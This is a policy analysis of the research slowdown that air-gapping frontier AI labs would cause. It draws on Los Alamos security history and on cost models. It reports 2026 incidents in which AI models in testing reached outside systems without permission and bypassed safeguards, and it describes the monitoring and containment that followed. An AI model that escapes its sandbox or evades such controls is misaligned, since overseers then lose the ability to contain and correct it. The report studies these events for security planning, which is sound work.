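The spokesman also described "a real exodus" from Los Alamos's main computer science group to better-paid private jobs. This was near the end of the dot-com boom, when programmers were in demand everywhere, so some would have left regardless of the security rules.

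However, foreign students grew from 16% of total staff in the department's unclassified laboratories in 1996 to 19% in 2000, according to Hamre. These figures end too early to show the full effect of the security measures.

### The 2004 stand-down at Los Alamos

On 7 July 2004, Los Alamos staff reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials said employees had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to cover up what happened, according to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). The laboratory had recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the previous 12 months, up from 81 in fiscal year 2002. On 16 July the director, Peter Nanos, halted all work that officials had not designated as critical.

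Work resumed at very different speeds, depending on its risk.

| Type of work | Activities | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, such as administration and unclassified computing | 341 | 75% by 31 July 2004, all by 18 August |
| Moderate risk, such as light laboratory work | 25 | 83% by 25 October, all by 16 December |
| High risk, such as work with nuclear materials or classified disks | 18 | 21% by 25 October, 78% by 3 February 2005, all by 27 May |

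The stand-down officially lasted a little over ten months. Physics Today's *Nanos Leaves Los Alamos* (2005) put it at nearly seven months, probably because the last library of classified disks reopened in late January. For most employees it lasted a few weeks. Los Alamos scientists could not do classified computing for two months, although the supercomputers kept running and staff at other laboratories used them.

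The Energy Department concluded that the two disks reported missing from Los Alamos had never existed, and the FBI agreed, according to AP's *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005). Staff had recorded bar codes for disks that nobody then made. Two employees had signed an inventory sheet listing the disks without taking an inventory. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reported that the laboratory fired both and said it might have solved the mystery quickly if they had taken one. Baker and Hamilton had warned four years earlier that fear of punishment would make people hide mistakes, though nobody has shown that fear motivated these two.

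Los Alamos held about 35,000 classified disks and similar items at the time. If clerks made a mistake with one item in 10,000, a full inventory would wrongly show three or four items as missing. An AI developer that tracked every drive on an isolated network would face the same problem and would need a way to investigate discrepancies without stopping research.

### What the stand-down cost

Los Alamos estimated the cost at $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that oversees the laboratory, gave an upper limit of $370 million. Most of either sum went to salaries and support for people who could not do their normal work, which the laboratory would have paid for anyway.

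GAO explained the gap between the laboratory's and NNSA's estimates with a hypothetical unit whose labor costs $10,000 a day. Its staff spend 40% of their time on low-risk work, 50% on moderate-risk work and 10% on high-risk work. Once everything except the high-risk work had resumed, the laboratory's method counted a loss of $1,000 a day, while NNSA's counted the full $10,000 until the last activity resumed. NNSA knew that its method overstated the loss, but it had no reliable record of who was doing what.

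GAO accepted neither figure. The laboratory's estimate left out the cost of support staff who had returned to work while the research they supported was still halted. Including them would have raised it to about $155 million. A larger problem was that nobody had recorded the hours employees spent on the stand-down. NNSA asked the laboratory to reconstruct some of them, and the laboratory replied that this would take more than 16,000 staff hours. Scientists who couldn't run experiments had written papers, made plans and caught up on postponed projects, and the laboratory could not tell how much of that they would have done anyway.

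Neither estimate included the cost of fixing about 3,000 less urgent safety and security problems after work resumed, or any later costs of delayed programs. Los Alamos spent about $2 billion a year, so the estimates equal about three weeks and nearly ten weeks of its spending. A laboratory that had one such shutdown every ten years would lose an average of 0.6% to 1.9% of its budget a year.

Laboratory and NNSA managers told GAO that almost all programs had recovered by the end of September 2005 and that the nuclear weapons program had changed only one major delivery date. Managers caught up by cancelling less important tests and using spare time in their schedules, and simulation staff worked overtime. The managers had reason to describe the recovery favorably, but GAO also checked with the military customers waiting for the weapons.

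Some losses were harder to recover. One plant demonstration was delayed by up to 18 months, at a cost of $14 million. Outside scientists lost at least 135 days of magnet use at a facility that draws researchers from around the world, and the laboratory had to fly several groups home.

A similar stoppage might cost an AI developer more, because its chips would stand idle unless another organization could use them. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 10,000 idle chips would cost about $29 million over two months, while the developer's competitors kept working.

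### Did people leave afterwards?

Staff at Los Alamos were furious about the laboratory's shutdown over safety and security. Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004) reported that the laboratory had fired four people and punished eight others. Brad Lee Holian, a physicist with 32 years there, said that spending a day each on safety and security might have been useful, but that a two-month shutdown made no sense. John Holzrichter, who had retired from Lawrence Livermore, worried that young scientists would avoid the weapons laboratories and that those who came would find their mentors gone.

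Retirement figures give some support to the second worry. About 3% of the workforce retired in fiscal year 2003 and 3.1% in 2004, according to the Daily Nexus, a student newspaper at the University of California, which managed the laboratory. By mid-2005, 178 people had declared retirement for that fiscal year and another 298 retirements were pending. If all had gone ahead, retirements would have risen by 90%, to nearly 6% of the workforce.

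The stand-down may have had little to do with this. The Energy Department had opened the management contract to competition, and the laboratory's spokesman said staff worried that a new manager would offer worse retirement benefits. He had an interest in blaming the contract rather than his own director, but the explanation is plausible, since people near retirement have a lot to lose from a change in pension rules. The two causes are also connected, because the department had opened the competition over alleged mismanagement.

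The exodus many people expected doesn't seem to have happened. *No brain drain seen at Los Alamos lab* (Physics Today, 2006) reports that about 95% of employees had responded to job offers from the new management team. Some of those responses may have been refusals, and the figure excludes people who had already left. The retirement figures also leave out younger scientists who resigned and candidates who never applied, the groups Holzrichter was worried about.

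### Why people stay in classified work

Baker and Hamilton thought many scientists had chosen the weapons laboratories because they considered the work essential to the country. The laboratories also have equipment that a physicist can't find elsewhere, such as machines that take X-ray images of mock weapons as they implode. The rush to retire in 2005 suggests that people valued stable jobs and good pensions too. Clearances can also raise pay, because employers would rather hire someone who already has a clearance than wait months for a new one to be approved.

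Secrecy deters other scientists mainly because it limits what they can publish. Universities and many companies judge scientists by their publications, so a physicist who spends ten years on classified problems may have little to show a hiring committee, and her referees may be unable to describe her best work. She can move more easily to another employer that does classified work if it will sponsor her clearance.

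These limits discourage people from joining, but they also make it harder to leave. A low departure rate at a secret laboratory therefore doesn't prove that its staff are content, since it may partly reflect how hard it is for them to find work elsewhere. Staff at a company that isolates them for the first time could leave more easily, because they arrived with records of public work and recent contacts. The company would be most at risk of losing them in the first year or two.

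### How AI researchers might respond

There may be no survey of AI researchers about clearances or air-gapped work. Apart from the opinions of Thiergart and Adler, the nearest evidence comes from programmers who turned down METR's paid trial rather than work partly without AI. They gave up money, but to avoid losing only one type of tool.

A developer could survey its staff anonymously before committing to a building. The questions would have to be concrete, because researchers might support "stronger security" in general and still object to leaving their phones at the door. The survey should describe a working week under the proposed rules and ask what raise, if any, would persuade the person to stay.

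Weapons laboratory staff are an imperfect guide to how AI researchers would react. They had accepted clearances and guarded buildings before 1999, and the new measures mainly added suspicion and the threat of punishment. AI researchers would have to adjust to the isolation itself, so they might react more strongly. But a developer could impose isolation without polygraph screening or zero-tolerance policies, which would avoid much of what the weapons scientists resented.

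Los Alamos could not match private salaries in 2000, while a frontier developer can offer large raises and company shares that employees receive only if they stay for several years. But rivals can match both, and California does not enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

Publishing limits would shock AI researchers less than they shock physicists arriving from universities, because frontier developers have already become more secretive. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing the model's size or training method. Researchers who have joined a frontier developer since then have probably accepted that much of their work will stay private. They can still point to released models they helped build, which weapons designers usually can't do. Researchers who study safety or the internals of models would lose more, since developers still publish some of that work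 and many of these researchers care about outside scrutiny.

Departures also weaken the protection that isolation is meant to provide, because researchers take their ideas with them. If some of a developer's isolated staff move to a rival with ordinary offices, a foreign intelligence service can try to steal the developer's ideas there.

### One company or all of them

The measures of 1999 and 2000 covered all three weapons laboratories, so a weapons designer could not avoid them by moving from Los Alamos to Livermore, and no private company was designing nuclear weapons independently. Computer scientists could leave for private companies, and the Los Alamos spokesman reported an exodus among them. Higher pay alone could explain their departures, so this is only weak evidence that scientists with few other possible employers stay when the same rules apply at every laboratory.

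A simple model shows how much a common rule might help AI developers. Suppose a company and its one rival each have 1,000 researchers. In a normal year, each company loses 60 researchers to the other and 40 to other places, such as universities, start-ups or other industries. The model gives staying, joining the rival and going elsewhere weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The probability of each choice is its weight divided by the sum of all three.

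Isolation makes a job less attractive, so it multiplies the weight of any isolated job by a factor f below 1. If only one company isolates its staff, the share who leave is

0.10 / (0.90f + 0.10)

The hybrid-work trial at Trip.com implied that full-time attendance raises departures by 50%. Applying that figure here gives 150 departures and an f of about 0.63. The other entries in the table follow from the same f.

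| People per year, company of 1,000 | No isolation | Only this company isolates | Both isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave for the rival | 60 | 90 | 59 |
| Leave for somewhere else | 40 | 60 | 62 |
| Arrive from the rival | 60 | 39 | 59 |
| Net loss | 40 | 111 | 62 |

If only one company isolates, it loses 71 more people a year than it did without isolation. If both isolate, each loses 22 more, so a common rule prevents about 70% of the extra loss. Part of the benefit comes from hiring, because a company that isolates alone attracts fewer of its rival's staff as well as losing more of its own to the rival.

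The result depends heavily on where departing staff go. If only 20 of the normal 100 departures went to the rival, the company would lose 57 more people a year by isolating alone and 41 more under a common rule. The rule would then prevent little more than a quarter of the extra loss.

It would also do nothing to keep people in the field. In the table, slightly more researchers leave for somewhere other than the rival when both companies isolate, because joining the rival no longer gets them out of the secure rooms. The model leaves out new graduates. If only one company isolates, a graduate who dislikes the rules can join its rival, but if every developer isolates, she may choose another field.

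If a security rule covered only American developers, researchers could avoid it by joining foreign ones, especially if a citizenship requirement would exclude them anyway. If it applied only to companies above a certain size, they could also join start-ups. Some senior researchers could raise enough money to found their own, and if the rule drove them to do so, their knowledge would move to companies with weaker security.

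A universal rule can also be too broad. Hamre criticized the Energy Department for applying the same measures to laboratories with very different needs. An AI rule could avoid this by applying at every developer, but only to staff who work with protected models and methods. Each company could then offer other jobs to researchers who refuse to work in secure rooms, instead of losing them.

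## What have AI developers done, and what do they say it cost?

OpenAI and Anthropic both cut models off from the live internet in 2026, but neither announced that its researchers would have to work on an isolated network. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from tighter security but gave no figure. The only percentage it published, about 20%, is the cost of monitoring models, not isolating them.

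### The record since July 2025

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted which employees could see sensitive algorithms and new products, moved some of its technology to offline computers, and begun controlling outgoing network traffic. OpenAI wanted to stop others from stealing its methods, so these limits applied mostly to people.

The measures developers took in 2026 applied mostly to models, after several incidents in which models in testing or training reached outside computer systems without permission. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it was imposing strict controls on the configuration of its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" while it fixed the weaknesses. It also said it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on the controls and their impact, so it has some internal account of how much they slowed research, but it has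 not published one.

On 7 August OpenAI added stricter controls for its more capable models because it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, could carry out very serious cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also paused internal activities that did not meet the new requirements and slowed Astra's development.

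OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the fullest account. Right after the July incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly. Staff then reviewed the remaining workloads (training runs, evaluations and other computing jobs) one at a time. Some could resume under the new controls, and others needed changes first. Researchers whose experiments only ran code may have lost a few days, while those who needed a web browser probably lost much more time.

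OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer and restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Smaller training runs and evaluations continued throughout, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. In mid-August, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, so other researchers waited longer.

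Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported on 31 August that the company had halted cyber evaluations run by outside organizations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic also reassigned some teams, and that each had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. The reassignments took up researchers' time, though Axios doesn't give the number of people or weeks.

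OpenAI paused frontier training again after another incident on 20 September and resumed on 1 October. It decided not to resume training the model involved, according to Clubic, so at least some of the computing used for that run was wasted.

On 9 October Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reported that the limits would last until the company could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. Anthropic discontinued some public evaluations and moved others offline. Before imposing the limits, it had expanded its review beyond cybersecurity tests. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, noted that the problems had also appeared when staff used Claude for internal work.

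Anthropic intends to move the AI agents its staff use to centralized, isolated infrastructure and to check them more often with automated safety classifiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*. Engineers could still work from home, but their agents would run on machines they don't control, with fewer network connections than their laptops have.

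Two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, on 23 October, OpenAI said that it would train frontier models without any internet access, which is model isolation.

### Training on a stored web

OpenAI still needs to train its models on web tasks because many of its recent models power agents that browse websites and use apps for people. For this training, it built what it calls an "offline world" of indexed and stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The models still have browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but nothing they do there reaches a live site. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) adds that the training material includes simulated versions of the internet.

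Suppose a model is learning to find a museum's opening hours. It types a query, an index returns a list of stored pages, and the model opens one. If the task is to book a ticket, stored pages aren't enough, because something has to respond when the model fills in the form. Somebody has to build a simulated booking site, which is more work than saving a page.

Gaps in the stored collection matter more in long tasks. If a share c of the pages a model tries to open are in the collection and a task takes n pages, the chance that all of them are there is cⁿ. With 98% of pages stored and 20 pages per task, a model would find all 20 only 67% of the time. With 99.5% stored, the chance rises to 90%. The actual effect would be smaller, because a model can often find the same fact on another page and the developer can write tasks around pages it already has. But models also try to open pages that the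 developer didn't anticipate and so didn't store.

Stored web pages also let researchers compare attempts directly, because every attempt uses the same material. Live pages change, so if a model fails on Monday and succeeds on Friday, the model may have improved or the page may have become easier to read.

OpenAI says the live internet isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation". The company is well placed to know, but it had used the offline web for a few months at most and has not published a comparison of models trained with and without live access. UNN, relaying TechCrunch, reported that it remains unknown how well the approach works compared with training on the open internet.

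OpenAI didn't list the evaluations that do need live access. Likely examples are tests of whether a model can handle that day's news or an online shop that redesigned its checkout the week before. The evaluations that Anthropic dropped were public ones, which developers use to compare their models with other companies' models. A laboratory that runs such a test on stored pages while its rivals use the live web can't be sure the scores are comparable.

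OpenAI plans to train offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company didn't explain what those improvements would be.

### Isolation, monitoring and pauses

The reported costs have three different sources, and only some of them would recur in a developer that had been isolated from the start.

| Reported cost | What it paid for | Size given | Would it recur? |
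|---|---|---|---|
| Moving workloads to more secure environments | Isolation | "Great cost and delays" | Mostly once, then for each new kind of experiment |
| Building the offline web | Isolation | None | Yes, since stored pages go out of date |
| Dropping some public evaluations | Isolation | None | Until the developer finds offline versions |
| Attacking its own environments to find weaknesses | Checking that isolation works | "Substantial compute" | Yes |
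| Watching models for dangerous behavior | Monitoring | About 20% of the computing monitored | Yes |
| OpenAI's two pauses | Time to repair and test safeguards | Two weeks and eleven days | Only after another serious failure |

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" from the engineering work needed to meet its higher standards for research environments. Those standards include cutting riskier workloads off from the internet, separating programs more strongly, sharing fewer services and improving security logs. OpenAI has not said how much each change contributed to the cost and delays. It also had reason to emphasize the burden, since governments and the public were asking whether it took the incidents seriously.

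OpenAI estimated that its monitoring system adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored, and said the figure varies a lot between workloads. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing. The investigators examine what the model did and whatever reasoning is available.

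If monitored inference makes up a share s of a cluster's work, monitoring increases the computing the cluster needs by a fraction 0.2 × s. A fully occupied cluster then completes 1/(1 + 0.2 × s) as much research as before.

| Share of the cluster's work that is monitored inference | Research lost on a full cluster |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 100% | 17% |

Reinforcement learning is probably near the bottom of this table, because models spend much of that training producing attempts at tasks. Training a model to predict text involves little inference, so monitoring it would add almost nothing. OpenAI has not published the share for its own clusters.

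Monitoring also takes people's time. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A false alarm that stops a run for two hours takes up about 1% of that run's week. This is a minor problem if it happens once a month, but daily false alarms would stop the run 8% of the time.

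OpenAI kept monitoring its models as well as isolating them, and after attacks by its own test agents it added checks for models that try to cooperate with each other. The company said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) that it had reserved substantial computing power for continuous testing of this kind. It uses the results in deciding whether frontier training can go ahead, and Clubic reports that it now requires a simulated attack before every frontier run. A research team with a new run ready has to wait for that test to finish or schedule it in advance.

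The two pauses are easier to measure. A project stopped by both could have lost up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year, but few projects would have lost all of that time. In August, smaller training runs continued, and researchers on a paused project could analyze old results or write code. The September pause seems to have been broader, since OpenAI said it resumed both reinforcement learning and inference on 1 October.

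OpenAI paused work both times because its isolation was incomplete or had failed, not because of isolation itself, and used the time to make repairs. A developer that built isolated environments without rushing would still pay for the engineering, the offline web and the testing, but it might avoid much of the lost time.

None of these figures measures how losing internet access would burden researchers, because OpenAI's researchers kept theirs. Moving them onto an isolated network would add the queues, secure rooms and vetting that OpenAI has so far avoided. Training environments that run from stored pages and packages could move to an isolated network without much rebuilding, so the remaining work would be moving the tools that people use.

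### The objection to acting alone

Developers have been more reluctant about the strictest security levels, partly because they don't want to bear the burden while competitors don't. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's plan for responding to dangerous capabilities, treats stronger security as a trade-off against the pace of innovation. In the 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of the recommended measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, because some measures benefit society much less if only one company applies them.

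Anthropic took a similar position when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It separated the measures it would take regardless of what others did from those it recommended for the whole industry. It also cited RAND's judgment that nobody can yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, also doubted that the added security would justify the burden for a company acting alone. According to UNN, he called that burden a "huge overhead" and a "tax" shortly before OpenAI announced its offline training.

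The objection is strong when the danger is theft. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and a foreign intelligence service tries to steal from all of them. It has a 50% chance of success against an ordinary developer and a 10% chance against an isolated one, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it gets at least one model is:

- 97% if nobody isolates, since 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97
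- 94% if one developer isolates, since 1 − 0.9 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94
- 41% if all five do, since 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

The first developer to isolate bears the full burden of isolation but lowers the thief's chance of getting a model by less than three percentage points. The probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the models are close substitutes and the thief needs only one. It weakens if one developer is well ahead, because a rival's model is then a poor substitute. Isolation also benefits the leader directly by keeping its methods from competitors as well as foreign governments.

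It applies much less to the danger that models damage outside systems, which a developer can reduce on its own. If five developers' models would each cause two such incidents a year, a developer that prevents its own removes two of the ten, whatever the others do. It also avoids the investigations and bad publicity those two would bring. This may explain why Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted their models without waiting for an industry-wide rule, while both frameworks are tentative about the measures needed against the most capable states.

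Companies can partly answer the objection by coordinating. Axios reported that the frontier developers had signed a joint letter on "pacing" their work, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. A letter about pace doesn't commit anyone to a particular network design, so a company considering staff isolation still couldn't count on its rivals to do the same.

### Why disconnecting models is hard

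An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whose role the company had previously confirmed, said in September that almost every post he published on X drew five to ten comments asking why OpenAI didn't simply unplug its models. He thought the comments showed how little outsiders understood about training and evaluation at frontier laboratories.

According to UNN, he explained that training runs need many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test the environments in which models train. An edit may make a safe setting unsafe. If 2,000 researchers each changed one environment a day, and one change in 10,000 accidentally opened a connection, a new opening would appear about every five working days. InfoCom reports that OpenAI traced the September incident to an incorrect setting, which is consistent with his explanation.

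Disconnecting every environment at once would break those that rely on outside resources. An environment that teaches a model to repair software may download packages each time it starts, and another may call an outside service to check answers. Someone has to find each dependency, copy or replace it, and confirm that the training task still works. If a laboratory had 5,000 environments and each took an engineer one day, one person would need about 22 years to finish, and 250 people would need a month. These numbers are illustrative, but work on that scale could help explain why OpenAI was still moving workloads more than a month after the July incident.

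The engineer argues only that this is difficult, and his own company removed live access from all its frontier training within weeks. A developer can put the rule at the edge of the network, where researchers can't change it, so that a mistake in one environment doesn't open a path to the internet. Researchers lose flexibility, because they have to ask somebody to copy in each new outside resource and wait in a queue much like the ones for code and packages.

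This burden also grows with the number of different environments rather than the number of chips. A company that trains one model on a fixed set of tasks could isolate it fairly easily, but a laboratory whose researchers invent new tasks every day would have to keep isolating new environments.

### Preparing before the decision

Others reply that a developer can make isolation easier to adopt later without choosing it now. Cale, for example, plans to replace outside websites one at a time while staff still have full access. The SL5 Task Force takes the same approach on a larger scale, since it wants laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within months of deciding to.

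Events in 2026 support part of this argument. OpenAI stopped workloads before it knew which ones could run safely, so researchers had to wait while engineers sorted them. It could probably have restarted some sooner if it had already had an inventory of dependencies and a tested set of offline copies.

At an assumed $500,000 a year per engineer, the 22 years of work in the example above would cost about $11 million. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for eleven days would cost about $53 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, so the preparation would pay for itself if it had a one-in-five chance of preventing one such pause. If half the chips could do other useful work during the pause, the chance would need to be about two in five.

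Preparation doesn't prevent every pause. OpenAI had already built its offline web when the September incident happened, but it still stopped frontier training to strengthen the containment around it. Prepared developers can still expect interruptions, though shorter ones, and an environment may be less ready than it looks if nobody has attacked it in a test.

The cheap steps also mostly involve software. A laboratory can copy packages, list dependencies and test an internal assistant with little disruption. Secure rooms and vetted staff are expensive to keep in reserve, and the laboratory would have to start paying for them well before it knew whether it would use them.

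## How large could the total slowdown be?

A frontier developer that moved its research onto an isolated network might get about two-thirds as much research done as before. This estimate comes from a simple model with mid-range assumptions, and other reasonable assumptions give anything from 40% to more than 90%. No one seems to have measured the slowdown, and published forecasts mostly describe it without giving numbers.

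### What forecasters and security researchers expect

The most detailed forecast is AI 2027, a fictional scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, the US government gives an invented company two months to get security clearances for everyone who works on its models. Most employees get theirs in time, but the company sidelines or fires some non-Americans and people with suspect political views. AI 2027 calls the loss of staff "only somewhat costly", because AI systems already do much of the research by then.

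The scenario does include an estimate for a more extreme case. A month later in the story, removing every human researcher would slow the company's research by 50%. At that point the company runs 250,000 copies of a model that writes and tests code without help, so the figure is of little use for estimating the slowdown at a developer whose staff still direct most of the work. Like the rest of the scenario, it is an informed guess.

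*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, includes a table of "slowdown" percentages that rise to 40%. These measure how much one country's cyberattacks slow the other's AI research, and don't include any slowdown from a company's own security. Dean's staffing forecast is more useful here. Dean predicts that the number of people with access to more than a tenth of the company's most valuable recent findings will fall from 2,000 in December 2026 to 300 four months later, and to 100 by the end of 2027. Dean attributes this to firing, dividing staff into silos, and AI taking over research.

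Other writers agree that the slowdown would be large but don't estimate it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, by a staff member at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, argues that security strong enough to stop attacks by states would slow research "a lot", and that many people in the field underestimate this. The post lists causes such as waiting for approvals, false alarms that lock a researcher's workspace, limits on exporting data from experiments, and lower morale. It suggests that safety research may suffer more than other research, because much of it requires many people to experiment freely on the newest models.

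AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, calls SL5 "very costly", mainly because it would slow development. The blog describes this as an impression from conversations with security people. Nevo acknowledges a trade-off between speed and security but doesn't quantify it.

Most of these writers want stronger security, so they have little reason to exaggerate how much it slows research. But they belong to the same small community and may agree partly because they have talked to each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tell organizations to weigh the value of each research idea against the burden of protecting it, which requires at least a rough estimate of that burden.

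### A model with four terms

Research needs people and computing power, and isolation mostly affects the people. A standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, combines the two:

output = C^(1−a) × (E × L)^a

Every quantity except a is a fraction of its normal value, so output is 1 before isolation.

- **C** is the computing power available for research. It stays at 1 if the same chips keep running.
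- **L** is the share of research staff the developer admits to the isolated network.
- **E** is how fast each admitted person works compared with before.
- **a** is the weight of labor, between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, losing 10% of the labor reduces output by about 5%.

Suppose losing some of her tools makes 30% of a researcher's work take 1.5 times as long. Work that took 100 hours now takes 70 + 45 = 115, so her speed is 100/115, or about 0.87, of what it was. Suppose she also loses 8 hours of a 40-hour week to waiting, counting only hours when she has nothing else useful to do. That leaves 80% of her time, so E is 0.87 × 0.8, or about 0.70.

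If the developer admits only 60% of its staff, as a citizenship rule might require, E × L is about 0.42. With a at 0.5 and C at 1, output is the square root of E × L, or 65% of normal, and a 12-month project takes about 18.6 months. If a is 0.2, output is 84% of normal and the project takes about 14.3 months.

All of these inputs are assumptions. The evidence on lost tools, waiting and vetting makes them plausible but does not establish any of them for an AI laboratory.

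With a at 0.5, output in the example would fall to 77% from excluding 40% of the staff alone, to 89% from waiting alone, and to 93% from slower tasks alone. Excluding staff therefore reduces output more here than the other two combined.

### How much labor matters compared with chips

The value of a is uncertain, but some forecasters' published guesses imply one. According to AI Lab Watch, AI that made a company's employees 10 times faster would speed up overall AI progress only about 3 times, because computing power matters more than labor. In the model, that means 10^a = 3, so a is about 0.48 and output in the example would be 66%.

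AI 2027 implies a lower value for coding. In the scenario, a company runs the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times faster than a person, which makes its progress on algorithms only 4 times faster. Assuming the company previously had 1,000 engineers, its coding labor has grown 1,500-fold, so a is ln 4 / ln 1,500, or about 0.19. Later in the scenario, 300,000 copies of a stronger model, each thinking about 50 times faster than a person, make progress 50 times faster. The same calculation gives about 0.41, but these copies are also better researchers than any human, so some of the gain comes from quality.

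The published guesses run from about 0.2 to 0.5. They all concern adding labor, but isolation reduces it. The model assumes that a is the same whether labor is added or removed, which may be wrong. If a laboratory already has more coders than its chips can keep busy, adding coders helps little, but removing most of them could leave the chips without good experiments to run.

Output in the example would be lower if labor and computing power were poor substitutes for each other. If they count equally and have the elasticity of substitution of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for stages of software production, output is (½C⁻³ + ½(E × L)⁻³)^(−1/3), which gives 51% instead of 65%. This is probably too pessimistic, because the same formula implies that 10 times as much labor would raise output by only 26%, far less than the threefold gain that AI Lab Watch expects.

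### Which assumptions change the result most

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as in the 65% example.

| Assumption | Milder value | Output | Harsher value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of labor (0.5) | 0.2 | 84% | 0.7 | 54% |
| Staff admitted (60%) | 95% | 81% | 40% | 53% |
| Hours lost to waiting each week (8) | 2 | 70% | 16 | 56% |
| Slower tasks (30% take 1.5 times as long) | 10% take 1.5 times as long | 68% | 50% take twice as long | 57% |

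Varying the weight of labor changes the result most, by 30 percentage points, although the harsher value is higher than any published guess. The share of staff admitted changes it almost as much, and developers can often control that share, unlike the weight of labor. A laboratory that vets people privately might admit nearly everyone.

If a stays at 0.5 and the other three assumptions take their milder values, output is 93% of normal and a 12-month project takes about 13 months. With their harsher values, output is 40% of normal and the project takes 30 months. Much of the range therefore depends on how well the developer designs its rules, transfer queues and internal tools.

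An organization without a good AI model on its own network would slow down more than the one in the example. If losing AI assistants cut each person's speed by a further 23%, in line with the software releases in Demirer and colleagues' data, output would be 57% instead of 65%.

### Who counts as admitted

Setting L to 0.6 assumes that people outside the network contribute nothing, which is too pessimistic if they can test ideas on public models or build tools. If they were half as useful as before, L would be 0.8 and output would be 75%.

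The formula also assumes that 600 people do 60% as much useful work as 1,000. They probably do more, because large research teams duplicate some work and spend time coordinating. If useful labor grew only with the square root of the number of people, output in the example would be 73%. But a laboratory loses more when the excluded people are its best. If the excluded 40% had done half of its research, output would be 59%.

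Dean's staffing forecast shows how much a very strict rule could slow research before AI does much of the work. If a developer cut its research staff from 2,000 to 300 and everything else stayed as in the example, output would fall to 32% of its original level, and a 12-month project would take more than three years. The actual loss might be smaller, because people outside Dean's inner group could still work on parts of the research.

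### Output, project length and AI progress

The same loss sounds larger or smaller depending on the measure. In the main example, a developer does 35% less research in a year, which means a fixed project takes 55% longer. Comparing estimates requires knowing which measure each one uses.

A third measure, the overall progress of a developer's models, would fall less. AI 2027 attributes about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. If isolation cut progress on algorithms to 65% of normal and the developer kept adding chips at the usual rate, overall progress would be (65% + 100%)/2, or about 82% of normal. At that rate, a developer that started six months ahead of a rival moving at normal speed would stay ahead for almost three years.

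This depends on chips arriving on schedule. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars, though he proposes that the government own them. If a developer had to pay for them and could afford 10% fewer chips for research, C would be 0.9 and research output would fall from 65% to 61%. A delay in opening the secure buildings could reduce output more, since the developer might have nowhere to put new chips.

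### One-time and lasting costs

The figures above are for a developer that has already adjusted to working in isolation. The transition adds further slowdown, and how much depends on how early the developer prepares.

Vetting is the clearest example of a one-time loss. Suppose a developer switched to isolation on the day its staff applied for government clearances, and nobody could enter until their own clearance was granted. With the processing times estimated earlier for a team of 1,000, output would average about 37% of normal in the first year, compared with 65% later. The one-time loss would be about 3.3 months of normal work. The lasting loss is a little over four months of normal work every year, so it would exceed the one-time loss within the first year of settled operation. Applying for clearances a year before the switch would avoid most of the one-time loss.

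People disagree about how long the rest of the move would take. Dean estimates that going from SL3 to SL5 for model weights would take about 12 months with a top-priority government effort. At a November 2024 workshop on AI security, 15 of 27 poll respondents doubted that a frontier developer could reach SL5 in under six months, even with a government budget of more than $100 billion, while six thought it could. AI Lab Watch thinks doing it in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. These estimates are compatible with the SL5 Task Force's six-month target, because the task force starts counting only after years of preparation.

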